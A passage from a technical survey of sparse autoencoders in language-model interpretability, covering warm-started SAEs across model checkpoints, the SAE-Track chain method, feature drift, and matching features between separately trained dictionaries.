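The comparison also leaves out the tokens used to train the base SAE, which is fair if someone has already published one. A team that needs both a base SAE and a chat SAE would use 805 million tokens with a warm start and 1.6 billion without, or about half as many. A team that needs only the chat SAE and has no base SAE would save nothing. The saving grows with the number of checkpoints. If 5 million tokens were enough for each update, SAEs for ten checkpoints would take 845 million tokens instead of 8 billion. Xu and colleagues save tokens in the same way, training later SAEs on far fewer than the first.

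By a rough count, collecting activations by running Mistral up to layer 16 takes about as much compute per token as training an SAE of this size, and using fewer tokens reduces both. But a team that trains several SAEs can share one set of activations among them, so training from scratch takes less compute than the token count suggests. Generating chat replies, as McDougall and colleagues did, takes extra compute that ordinary text doesn't require.

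Tuning and relabelling are also missing. The Mistral researchers' first settings worked, but other teams may need several attempts. At Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million features, new descriptions for this SAE would cost about $26. *Group-SAE* (2024), a paper on cheaper SAE training, says that even automated interpretation can cost thousands of dollars. A warm start avoids this expense only if the old labels are still accurate, and checking them also takes work.

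The experiment lacks a control SAE trained from scratch on just 5 million tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from scratch on 5 million to 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens differed only modestly from the full-data SAEs in loss recovered. If the same is true of Mistral, much of the 160-fold saving would have been available without a warm start. This evidence is indirect, because Ghosh and colleagues used different models and the same number of optimisation steps for every token budget. A plain 5-million-token run would have fewer steps and might do worse.

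The features were much less similar. In one SAE design, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens and 29% of those learned from 50 million had a close one-to-one match in the 500-million-token SAE. Limited data explains only part of the mismatch, since SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different features even with full training. Still, these results suggest that a short run from scratch can reproduce most of an SAE's reconstruction quality but few of its features. The stronger reason for a warm start is therefore that it begins with features people have already studied.

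### What a short fine-tune changes

Karvonen tested a short fine-tune without changing the model or the layer. After training the SAE as usual, Karvonen trained it on 25 million more tokens with an extra loss term that measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This reduced the increase in the model's loss caused by the SAE by 20–50%.

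A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights achieved over half of this improvement. It could shift the encoder's rows only along the same two directions, so it couldn't adjust tens of thousands of features independently. Much of the gain must therefore have come from a simple correction that many features shared.

The Mistral warm start may have worked similarly, by correcting a few outlier directions and leaving most features nearly unchanged. If so, the old labels would still mostly apply, but the SAE would have learned little about what was new in the chat model. Fitting a rank-2 update to the chat activations would test this explanation.

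Karvonen also compared the weights before and after the full fine-tune. Decoder vectors changed more than encoder vectors in the TopK SAEs and the larger L1 SAE. In the smaller L1 SAE, the encoder changed more, so checking only decoder similarity could miss the larger change.

Better predictions did not always make the features more useful. The L1 SAEs improved on tests of whether single features identify known concepts, but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The TopK SAEs showed smaller and less consistent changes. The Mistral SAE's good reconstruction scores likewise don't show that its features are interpretable, which was not tested.

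### Updating only part of the SAE

Freezing the SAE's encoder or decoder to protect its features' meanings may not work at a new checkpoint, and the toy dictionary shows why.

Suppose further training moves the place-name direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) and leaves the past-tense direction at (0, 1). A place name of strength 3 now has the activation (2.4, 1.8). Ignoring biases, the old SAE gives feature activations of 2.4 for place names and 1.8 for the past tense. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but its past-tense feature now also activates on every place name.

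- Training only the decoder can't fix this, because the frozen encoder still makes both features fire.
- Training only the encoder can't fix it either. The frozen directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the SAE needs both features to reconstruct (2.4, 1.8).
- Training both halves can fix it. Feature 1's decoder vector moves to (0.8, 0.6), and the first two encoder rows become (1.25, 0) and (−0.75, 1). Feature 1 then fires at 3 and feature 2 stays silent.

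The last solution also lowers the L1 penalty from 4.2 to 3, so the penalty pushes training toward it. Feature 1's decoder vector now has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with its old value, yet both labels are correct again. Some drift in the decoder vector may be necessary to keep a label accurate.

Freezing the decoder preserves every steering vector exactly, although the new model may respond to those vectors differently. Freezing the encoder preserves the rule that turns a model activation into feature activations, but the features may still fire on different text, because the new checkpoint produces different activations from the same input.

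Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, adapted an SAE to new data while the underlying model stayed the same. They trained SAEs on the difference between an image generator's activations for harmful prompts and for safe rewrites. To extend an SAE from six categories of harm to sexual content, they froze the encoder and tuned only the decoder for one epoch, using 64 or 256 examples from the new category and drawing 20% of the training samples from the old categories.

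The experiment measured how often a prompt produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts. At a middle position in the FLUX.1 Dev model, tuning the decoder reduced this rate from 51% to 43% for sexual content and from 61% to 54% across all categories. At a late position, the rate for sexual content fell from 51% to 47%, but the overall rate rose from 58% to 60%. Without steering, the rates were 45% and 54%, so the adapted SAEs gave little or no benefit in this comparison. The full method, which also ranks positions and ways of steering before training, reduced the rates to 30% and 38%. The experiment shows that decoder tuning can adapt an SAE to new inputs with very little data. But because the model stayed the same, the experiment can't show whether a frozen encoder's features keep their meaning at a new checkpoint.

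Another option is to freeze the whole SAE and add new features. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a small second SAE to predict the first one's reconstruction error. They compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, giving each one a billion tokens of UN debates. Apart from full fine-tuning, every method added 1,024 features to the old SAE:

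| | General text: explained variance | General text: L0 | UN debates: explained variance | UN debates: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |
| New features from random weights | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| Most-changed features from the fine-tuned SAE | 0.719 | 50 | 0.703 | 57 |

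Full fine-tuning fit the debates best by far but made the fit to general text much worse. The run was 200 times as long as the Mistral warm start and used only one kind of text, so it is an extreme case. Adding features preserved the old dictionary completely but fit the debates less well than full fine-tuning did.

One could use the same method at a new checkpoint. Old features would keep their indices and weights, and new concepts would get new indices with no inherited labels. But the old features would keep any errors caused by the change in the model, as in the toy example. Koriagin and colleagues changed the text, not the model, so their results don't show how serious these errors would be.

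### The risk of missing new features

In a warm-started SAE, every feature is already in use when training starts. When the new model represents a new concept, the old features that point in roughly the right direction will fire, and gradient descent will adjust them. In a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, features that don't fire receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. The SAE may therefore represent the new concept as a mixture of old features and never learn a separate feature for it.

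A short fine-tuning run is more likely to miss rare concepts. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens will appear about 50 times in 5 million tokens, compared with 8,000 times in 800 million. Leaving that concept out of the dictionary would barely change average reconstruction scores.

The last row of the table shows a possible example. Fine-tuning every weight greatly improved the fit to the UN debates, but the features that changed most added almost nothing when Koriagin and colleagues transferred them to the old SAE. They suggest that these features were still tied to the general-text concepts they started from. The improvement may also have been spread across so many features that 1,024 of them couldn't reproduce it.

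Ordinary neural networks have a related problem. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied networks whose training data arrive in chunks. At each new chunk, they compared continuing to train the existing network on all the data so far with starting again from random weights. The warm-started networks performed significantly worse. Warm starts helped when labelled data were scarce, but harmed performance on unseen examples when data were plentiful.

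Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, scales down the old weights and adds a small amount of fresh random weights:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{start}} = a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}} + b\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{random}}.$$

*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), a later study of the method, uses $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so for a decoder vector of length 1, these values would give a cosine similarity with the old vector of about $0.4/\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.97$. The feature would start close to its old direction, so its index might keep its meaning. It is unknown whether the added noise would help an SAE learn new concepts. The original problem may not apply to SAEs, because Ash and Adams studied networks that learn from labelled examples.

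Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result on artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated activations from 100 known concepts and tried to recover those concepts by classical dictionary learning. This method has no trained encoder and alternates between finding the best sparse combination of dictionary entries for each activation and updating the dictionary. They scored each dictionary by how closely the recovered concepts tracked the true ones (1 is perfect) on combinations of concepts that were absent from training.

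When the method started from a TopK SAE's decoder, its score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds, whereas from random directions it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The old decoder therefore saved time without changing the final score. With 5,000 or more concepts, the old decoder no longer helped because neither start led to a good dictionary.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the same concepts and directions throughout, so the SAE's decoder was an imperfect estimate of the same directions they were trying to find. At a new checkpoint, by contrast, some directions have moved and some concepts may be new. The count of 5 rounds also excludes the SAE's own training, and the score ignores the order of the features, so it doesn't show whether each feature kept its index.

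A direct test would train two SAEs on the same new checkpoint, one starting from the old SAE's weights and one from random weights. Both would have the same number of features, training text, L0 and compute, and the comparison would be repeated across several budgets and seeds. A third SAE, trained from scratch on the full original budget, would show how much each short run had missed. None of the experiments above included this comparison. The Mistral researchers gave their two SAEs very different budgets. Ghosh and colleagues varied the budget only for training from scratch. Koriagin and colleagues used equal budgets but didn't train an SAE from scratch or use a new checkpoint.

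Reconstruction scores alone would not be enough to tell whether a warm-started SAE learns new features as well as one trained from scratch. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the model on invented subjects, such as a fictional city or a made-up programming language, at several frequencies, and check whether any single feature in each SAE reliably detects each subject. If the warm-started SAE matched the other on reconstruction but detected fewer subjects, it would be preserving old features at the expense of new ones. Researchers could use the rarest subjects to measure how many tokens a warm start needs before it can learn them.

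## Carrying one dictionary through a whole training run

Each warm start described so far was a single transfer from a base model to a chat model. Pretraining produces a long series of checkpoints, and a researcher needs dictionaries for many of them to find out when a feature appeared or changed. The feature indices must also correspond from one dictionary to the next.

Neither frozen reuse nor training from scratch provides one dictionary for a whole training run. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tries both on Pythia-160M, one of a family of small models with public checkpoints. It applies SAEs to the model's unembedding, the weights that turn the last activation into next-token scores. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints each fit their own checkpoint, but they had a much higher L0, and their feature indices didn't correspond across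 checkpoints.

A third option is a chain of warm starts, which Xu and colleagues built in SAE-Track. SAE-Track is the fullest record so far of what happens to features that keep their index while the underlying model changes.

### How the chain works

The first SAE starts from random weights and trains at length on activations from the first checkpoint. The second starts from the first SAE's weights and trains briefly on activations from the second checkpoint, the third starts from the second, and so on. Each update needs only the newest checkpoint and the newest SAE, so the chain can grow while the language model is still training. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could use the chain to notice unwanted features as they form. An alarm attached to a feature index would be useful only if the index still referred to the same feature after each update.

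Their main results come from the residual stream just before layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They repeated the work at four deeper layers, on the 160M and 1.4B versions of Pythia, and on two GPT-2 replications trained by Stanford researchers.

Pythia has 154 checkpoints, saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. SAE-Track uses the first 33 and then every fifth, on the grounds that features change more slowly later in training. The first two SAEs in the chain are therefore one training step apart, while those after step 23,000 are 5,000 steps apart.

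### The continuity theorem

A short theorem motivates the method. It formalises the argument from the first section that one step of gradient descent moves an activation by at most $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The theorem assumes that the gradient's length has a limit $G$ and that the activation moves at most $L$ times as far as the weights below it, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ is the activation of a given token in a given text after $t$ training steps, then for any small distance $\epsilon$,

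$$\eta < \frac{\epsilon}{LG} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \mathbf{x}^{(t-1)}\| < \epsilon.$$

This argument is weaker when checkpoints are widely spaced. Over 5,000 steps, the bound is 5,000 times as large as for one step, so keeping neighbouring SAEs within $\epsilon$ of each other would require a learning rate 5,000 times smaller. This assumes the worst case, in which every step pushes the activation the same way. If the steps pushed in unrelated directions, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, to about 71 times that of a single step. The theorem doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth. Gaps between checkpoints matter most when the model is changing fastest. The schedule is dense up to step 512, but the next two checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the model is still changing quickly.

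The choice of optimiser is another difficulty. Developers normally train language models with Adam, whose step size, as the previous section explained, depends mainly on the learning rate. With 100 million weights below the layer and a learning rate of 0.0003, one step could have a length of

$$0.0003 \times \sqrt{100{,}000{,}000} = 3,$$

however small the gradient was. A bound of the same kind still exists, but it depends on the number of weights instead of $G$.

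Even if the theorem held exactly, it would apply to activations, not features. In Chopra's fine-tuning experiments, small changes in activations accompanied much larger changes in SAE codes. Features in a chain can also change because the SAE is being trained again, and this would change them somewhat even if the activations stayed the same. So the theorem is a reason to expect the old weights to be a good starting point, and Xu and colleagues use it only for that.

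### What the chain costs

The published schedule for Pythia-410M gives the following totals:

| SAEs | Model checkpoints | Tokens for each SAE | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 300 million | 300 million |
| Next 4 | 1–4 | 5 million | 20 million |
| Remaining 52 | 5–148 | 15 million | 780 million |
| All 57 | | | 1.1 billion |

The printed schedule stops at checkpoint 148, but the results include an SAE for checkpoint 153. One more update would add 15 million tokens, or about 1%.

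Training each of the 57 SAEs from scratch on 300 million tokens would take 17.1 billion tokens, between 15 and 16 times as many as the chain. Nobody trained those 57 SAEs, though, and they might not need 300 million tokens each, since Xu and colleagues deliberately trained the first SAE for longer than it needed to converge. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on far fewer tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse. At 15 million tokens each, 57 separate SAEs would take 855 million tokens, which is fewer than the chain, but they might fit less well, and their features would be in 57 unrelated orders. As with a single warm start, the shared indices are a stronger reason to use the chain than the tokens it saves.

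The chain also makes sense only for someone who wants the intermediate SAEs. A researcher who needs an SAE only for the final checkpoint could train it from scratch on 300 million tokens instead of using 1.1 billion to reach it through 56 updates.

### What happened to the features

Xu and colleagues followed a feature by fixing its index and reading the text that activated it most strongly at successive checkpoints. They distinguished token-level features, which fire mainly on one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which fire on different tokens with related meanings. For example, "Authentication" and "getRole()" may both activate a feature for user authentication.

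They found three patterns. In maintaining, a feature fires on the same token throughout. In shifting, a token-level feature moves to a different token or becomes a concept-level feature. In grouping, a feature that at first fires on no recognisable pattern acquires one. Xu and colleagues give these examples from Pythia-410M:

| Feature index | Checkpoint 0 (untrained) | Checkpoints 15–21 | Checkpoint 153 (final) | Pattern |
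|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61632 | "information" | "information" | "information" | Maintaining |
| 40671 | "ignorance" | "Function" in code; "graisse" in French | "Function" in code | Shifting to a token |
| 30867 | words such as "Cataldo" and "Catalyst" | "Catalan"; names such as "Louisa" | Spanish names such as "Luis" and "Fernando" | Shifting to a concept |
| 36072 | no clear pattern | "compelling", "uneasy" and others | "compelling", "credible" | Grouping into a concept |
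| 58153 | no clear pattern | scraps of laboratory writing | "BMRP", a code in specimen numbers | Grouping into a token |

All five features kept their index throughout training, but for two of them, a label written at the start would have been wrong by the end, and two others had nothing to label at the start. A warm start therefore doesn't guarantee that an index keeps its meaning, at least over a whole training run.

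Few people would label an untrained model's features, so the middle column is more relevant to existing labels. Checkpoints 15 to 21 correspond to steps 5,000 to 11,000, or roughly 3% to 8% of training. Feature 30867 was still changing after that, from Catalan and Louisa to Spanish names, and features 36072 and 58153 had not yet stabilized. But Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the patterns, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

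Some changes would be easy to miss. At checkpoint 0, feature 20242 fired on the word "firm" in both senses, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the final checkpoint, its strongest examples were all about companies. Someone who had labelled it "the word firm" and looked only at those examples would think the label was still right, even though the feature had become narrower. To catch this, the check has to include text where the feature should fire if the label is right, such as a sentence about a firm mattress, as well as text where it does fire.

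Xu and colleagues judge features by reading their top examples by hand, which they acknowledge is subjective and hard to scale. They also leave out dead features and features that fire very rarely or weakly. This is reasonable in a study of how meanings develop, but when a feature dies, its label no longer works for anyone relying on it, so a count of surviving labels would have to treat dead features as failures.

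### Tokens before concepts

Token-level features were present from the start, while concept-level features emerged as the model trained. Two occurrences of the same token start from the same embedding, so even an untrained network gives them similar activations in similar contexts. Before training, nothing comparable makes the activations for "authentication" and "getRole()" similar.

To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens on which each feature fired most strongly at the final checkpoint. They ran earlier checkpoints on the same text, averaged the cosine similarity over all 300 pairs of activations, and subtracted the average for random tokens:

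$$M_i(t) = s_i(t) - r(t).$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the average similarity among the 25 tokens at step $t$, and $r(t)$ is the average among the random tokens. A high value of the measure means the model already represents the 25 tokens alike. The measure was typically high from the start for token-level features, while for concept-level features it began lower, rose gradually and levelled off. Features that fire on variants of one word, such as "utilize" and "utilized", were in between.

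This evidence about the model is fairly robust because the calculation does not use the early SAEs. The chain is used only at the final checkpoint, to choose the 25 tokens. For the same reason, the measure provides little evidence about labels, since $M_i(t)$ can be high at a checkpoint where feature $i$ fires on something else. A second version compares the tokens' SAE codes, so it does use the early SAEs, but it compares whole codes and could still be high if feature $i$ were inactive on all 25 tokens.

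### Directions that kept moving

Xu and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder vector with its final direction. Early in training, the cosine similarities were widely spread and mostly low, then they moved towards 1. Individual features tended to change little at first, then turn rapidly towards their final direction, then plateau.

Many decoder vectors kept moving after their features had acquired their final meanings. The previous section's toy example showed why this can happen, since feature 1 had to turn to keep its label accurate, though Xu and colleagues call the

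 movement counter-intuitive. Decoder drift is therefore a poor test of whether a label is still correct. It matters more for steering, because a vector saved from an early SAE may no longer match the direction the later model uses, even if the label still applies. It is safer to take the vector from the current SAE each time.

Some of the movement may come from the additional SAE training rather than from changes in the model. The chain trains on another 800 million tokens after the first SAE, and an SAE can keep changing over that much training even when its target stays the same. Measuring this effect requires a null step, which a later section covers.

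Work that doesn't inherit weights offers some support. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs on seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched the features afterwards. They also found that firing patterns settle early and decoder directions settle late.

Xu and colleagues count a feature as formed from the checkpoint at which it gains a meaning that it keeps until the end of training. Formed features therefore have stable meanings by definition, and nobody can identify them until training is over. Someone who labels a feature halfway through training can't use this result to tell whether the feature will keep its meaning.

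### Two checks on the method

A chain might produce misleading SAEs, so Xu and colleagues ran two experiments to validate it.

In the first, they trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint of Pythia-410M and compared it with the last SAE in the chain. Loss, squared error, explained variance and L0 behaved similarly during training, and the chain's SAE converged much faster. That SAE had been through every update, so if the old weights had trapped the dictionary in a poor solution, its reconstruction would probably have suffered by then.

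But similar training curves don't show that the two SAEs contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose found that changing the seed is enough to change some of them. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, reaches a related conclusion by analysing a linear autoencoder in place of the SAE. A linear autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using any directions that span the right subspace. This subspace can move when the model changes, and adapting the dictionary can remove the resulting error, but the analysis doesn't guarantee how individual features are organised afterwards. A real SAE has less freedom in its choice of directions because it is nonlinear and has a sparsity penalty, but low reconstruction error still doesn't show that its features have stayed the same.

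A more informative comparison would match features between the chain's last SAE and the one trained from scratch. It would also need a second SAE trained from scratch with another seed, as a baseline. If the chain's SAE matched these two about as well as they matched each other, there would be little sign that inheritance had distorted its features. The comparison should also cover earlier checkpoints, especially from roughly the first 10,000 steps, when the model was changing quickly and the SAE had only 15 million tokens to adapt.

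In the second experiment, reported in the 2025 revision of the paper, Xu and colleagues began with the final SAE and fine-tuned it through successively earlier checkpoints. They wanted to check whether early SAEs might use up the dictionary's capacity on simple features and leave no room for later, more complex ones. Features formed and aligned in much the same way as before, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints.

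The backward chain also inherits weights at every update, so this result can't rule out effects that occur in both directions. If each update turned every decoder vector slightly at random, for reasons unrelated to the model, SAEs close to the final one in the chain would still resemble it more than distant ones would, and the similarity would rise smoothly towards the end of training in both runs. Some of the general trend could arise this way, although the observed curves have more structure, with a sudden rise in the middle for many features.

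Running the chain in both directions suggests a useful test that the overall curves can't replace. An experimenter could start with the SAE for checkpoint 60, follow the chain forward to the end, and then follow it back to checkpoint 60. The model is the same at both ends of this loop, so if feature $i$ now fires on different tokens, the cause must be the path the SAE took, including the retraining itself. Repeating the loop over shorter and longer stretches would show how far a dictionary can be carried before its indices become unreliable.

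### Where tracking breaks down

Xu and colleagues say that consistently tracking every initial feature through training is not feasible, for several reasons. Tokens that the untrained model keeps apart can later have overlapping activations, so a feature that separated them loses its original definition. Checkpoints are too far apart for the change between them to be truly continuous. SAE training also selects one set of features out of many that could explain the same activations, and a later SAE need not include a feature for a token that had one earlier. They say SAE-Track is a tool for study and isn't meant to enforce consistent tracking.

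Another problem is what they call feature collapse. Very early in the training of some models, the activations of all tokens briefly point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. The measure $M_i(t)$ then stops working, because if random tokens have an average similarity of 0.99, no group of tokens can exceed it by more than 0.01. Such similar activations also make it hard for the SAEs to separate features. The chain became unstable around this point, and its features shifted abruptly.

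Only one of the five models they tested, the smaller GPT-2 replication, had a severe collapse, and they recommend analysing the checkpoints after it. Measuring the average similarity between random tokens at each checkpoint before extending the chain is a precaution that takes little compute. If the similarity approaches 1, labels from before the collapse should not carry over, and it may be better to start a new chain once the similarity has fallen.

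The evidence also comes from small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models take more compute to process at dozens of checkpoints, and outside researchers often can't get those checkpoints. OLMo's developers have released around a thousand or more per model family, but the developers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 have released no intermediate pretraining checkpoints. For now, only the developers of most widely used models could carry a dictionary through their pretraining. Xu and colleagues propose extending the method to fine-tuning, where the changes may be smaller, but they didn't test it there.

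### How small changes add up

Monitoring a chain by comparing each SAE only with the one before it can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.985 with its predecessor at every update, which is a turn of about 10 degrees. Each turn is small, but the total depends on how the turns combine.

If the turns are unrelated, each one is nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has plenty of room. Each update then multiplies the remaining similarity to the original by the same factor. If all the turns go the same way, the angles add:

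$$\text{unrelated turns: } (\cos 10^\circ)^n, \qquad \text{turns the same way: } \cos(n \times 10^\circ).$$

| Updates | Similarity to the previous SAE | Similarity to the original, unrelated turns | Similarity to the original, turns the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.985 | 0.87 | 0 |

The second column is the same whether the feature still points in nearly its original direction after nine updates or is perpendicular to it. The turns could also cancel out and return the feature to where it began. Over the 56 updates of the Pythia chain, even unrelated turns of this size would reduce the similarity to 0.42.

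A feature's firing pattern can change gradually in the same way. If each update replaced a random 5% of the tokens on which a feature fires, and none of them ever came back, the feature would keep 63% of its original tokens after nine updates and about 6% after 56. Comparing each SAE with the previous one would still show 95% agreement every time. Real features may first lose the tokens least central to their meaning and keep a stable core. Their labels would then stay accurate for longer than this calculation suggests, but confirming that requires a comparison with the original SAE.

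Each SAE in a chain must therefore be compared with the labelled SAE as well as with its immediate predecessor. Xu and colleagues use the final SAE as the reference in their plots, which suits a study of how features reach their mature form, but someone with labels from an earlier checkpoint needs to use that checkpoint instead. This means choosing a fixed set of text when the labels are written and saving every feature's activations on it, along with the decoder vectors. Running the same text through the new model and SAE at each later checkpoint, and comparing the activations with the saved ones, then reveals which features still fire where they used to.

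Comparing neighbouring checkpoints still helps show when a change happened. If feature 40671 no longer fires on "ignorance", going back along the chain can show whether it switched at a single update or drifted over many. A sudden switch may mean the checkpoints were too far apart, and adding checkpoints between them might preserve the feature.

Every SAE could also start from the labelled original instead of from its predecessor, so that each dictionary is only one update away from its labels, however many checkpoints have passed. But the original fits later checkpoints less and less well, so later updates have more to correct and may need more tokens. Xu and colleagues tested only starting from the predecessor, and it is an open question how far apart checkpoints must be before one large update preserves fewer meanings than many small ones.

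## Tracking features with separately trained or shared dictionaries

A chain of warm starts links each feature to its predecessor by index, even if the feature's meaning has changed. Researchers have also tracked features without inheriting weights, either by training a separate SAE at each checkpoint and matching similar features afterwards, or by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on all the checkpoints at once. Each method has its own test of whether two features are the same, so comparing them with the chain shows what a warm start gains and what it doesn't check.

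### Matching features after training

SAEs trained from scratch list their features in unrelated orders, so the pairing has to rely on what the features do. One way is to run both checkpoints on the same text, record every feature's activations, and correlate them. Suppose an old SAE and a new one, with three features each, give these activations on six tokens:

| | "Paris" | "Texas" | "walked" | "said" | "printf" | "void" |
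|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (place names) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 (past tense) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 (code) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| New 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| New 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

New 2 has a correlation of 0.89 with Old 1, and New 1 has the same correlation with Old 3. New 3's highest correlation is 0.39, with Old 1, but Old 1 correlates more strongly with New 2. One-to-one matching picks the set of pairs with the highest total correlation, so it pairs New 3 with Old 2, at a correlation of only 0.10. A minimum threshold then rejects that pair. The record will list the past-tense feature as lost and an unrelated feature as new, although the model may represent the past tense exactly as before.

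*Sparse Features Through Time*, an early project on Pythia-70M, matched features between SAEs trained on different checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues matched features by correlation in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each step, they trained a TopK SAE on each of four layers, with 32 features active per token. They compared neighbouring checkpoints on 20,000 tokens and accepted feature pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. That threshold is lenient, since it lets through pairs in which one feature's activations account for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

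They focused on 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger, each stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. At step 1,000, the features' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their decoder vectors were almost unrelated to the final vectors and converged over the rest of training.

The selection rule partly guarantees the result for firing patterns. A feature can't be stable at four of the six checkpoints unless it exists by step 40,000, and the matching keeps only features whose firing patterns stay similar. Stecher and colleagues argue that stricter selection strengthens the case for early formation, because all 37 features that were stable at all six checkpoints existed by step 1,000. But step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, so these features had to exist by then. The rule doesn't use decoder vectors, so their late convergence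 is better evidence, though separately trained SAEs would have somewhat different decoder vectors even if they were trained on the same checkpoint.

To test how much the decoder changes matter, the researchers put the step-1,000 decoder vectors back into the final SAEs. For the 51 features in Pythia-160M, this raised the model's loss by 0.96, compared with 0.90 for removing the features. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 0.61 and 0.52. Using the early decoder vectors was therefore no better than removing the features, which supports the earlier advice against reusing saved steering vectors. But the result may not hold for the features that people label. In Pythia-160M, removing 19 features with poor labels, many of which fire on corrupted characters, raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 barely raised it.

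The study also covers only the features that fire most often. Each Pythia-160M SAE has 49,152 features, and the average one fires on about 0.07% of tokens. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5%. At the end of training, only 2,408 of the nearly 200,000 dictionary entries across the four layers meet that threshold. A feature as specific as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge would probably fire too rarely to be included.

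The SAEs were trained on only 256,000 activations (128,000 according to an appendix), in 4,000 steps of 64. Even the shortest updates in SAE-Track used 5 million tokens and began from inherited weights. Stecher and colleagues ran a control with 1.28 million activations, but they give separate figures for only one layer, the last they studied in Pythia-160M. The number of active features there had fallen from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 of the model's training. Training the SAE longer produced 38 active features at the final checkpoint instead of 37, so the collapse probably reflects a change in the model. The control doesn't show whether longer training would have produced different features at the other layers.

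### Why separately trained dictionaries disagree

The past-tense feature in the example could disappear without any change in the model, because the new SAE had a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). TopK SAEs overlapped less than SAEs with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity. The overlap also fell as more features were active per token, and rose with longer training.

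In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

If each feature had an independent 75% chance of being matched in each round, only 18% would be matched in all six rounds, even if the model did not change. The true loss should be smaller, because the 75% is an average over a large group of features that recur in nearly every SAE and a smaller group that recur in almost none. It should therefore be possible to track the stable features across many checkpoints, but the unstable ones will seem to disappear at almost every checkpoint.

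The unstable features tend to matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and 39% of their machine-written labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11%. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from the SAE's reconstructions, taking out four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both explained variance and next-token predictions.

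Individual unstable features rarely recur across seeds, but their decoder vectors lie largely in a smaller subspace that is similar from seed to seed. Two SAEs may therefore describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the reconstruction error may not favour either pair strongly. Matching individual features can then count some as lost and others as new when nothing has left the model. Comparing the subspaces would avoid that mistake, but it wouldn't show which label to attach to which new feature.

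The same researchers pooled features from several SAEs and used the most stable ones to initialize new dictionaries, which they then tuned briefly. These dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. A team that expects to reuse feature labels across many checkpoints might benefit from building its first dictionary this way before labelling its features. But tuning moved some features towards directions that recur less often, so features that start stable may not stay that way.

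Training 96 SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability in a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 features, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, but only about 3% were stable when 256 were active, partly because 69% of the dictionary never fired.

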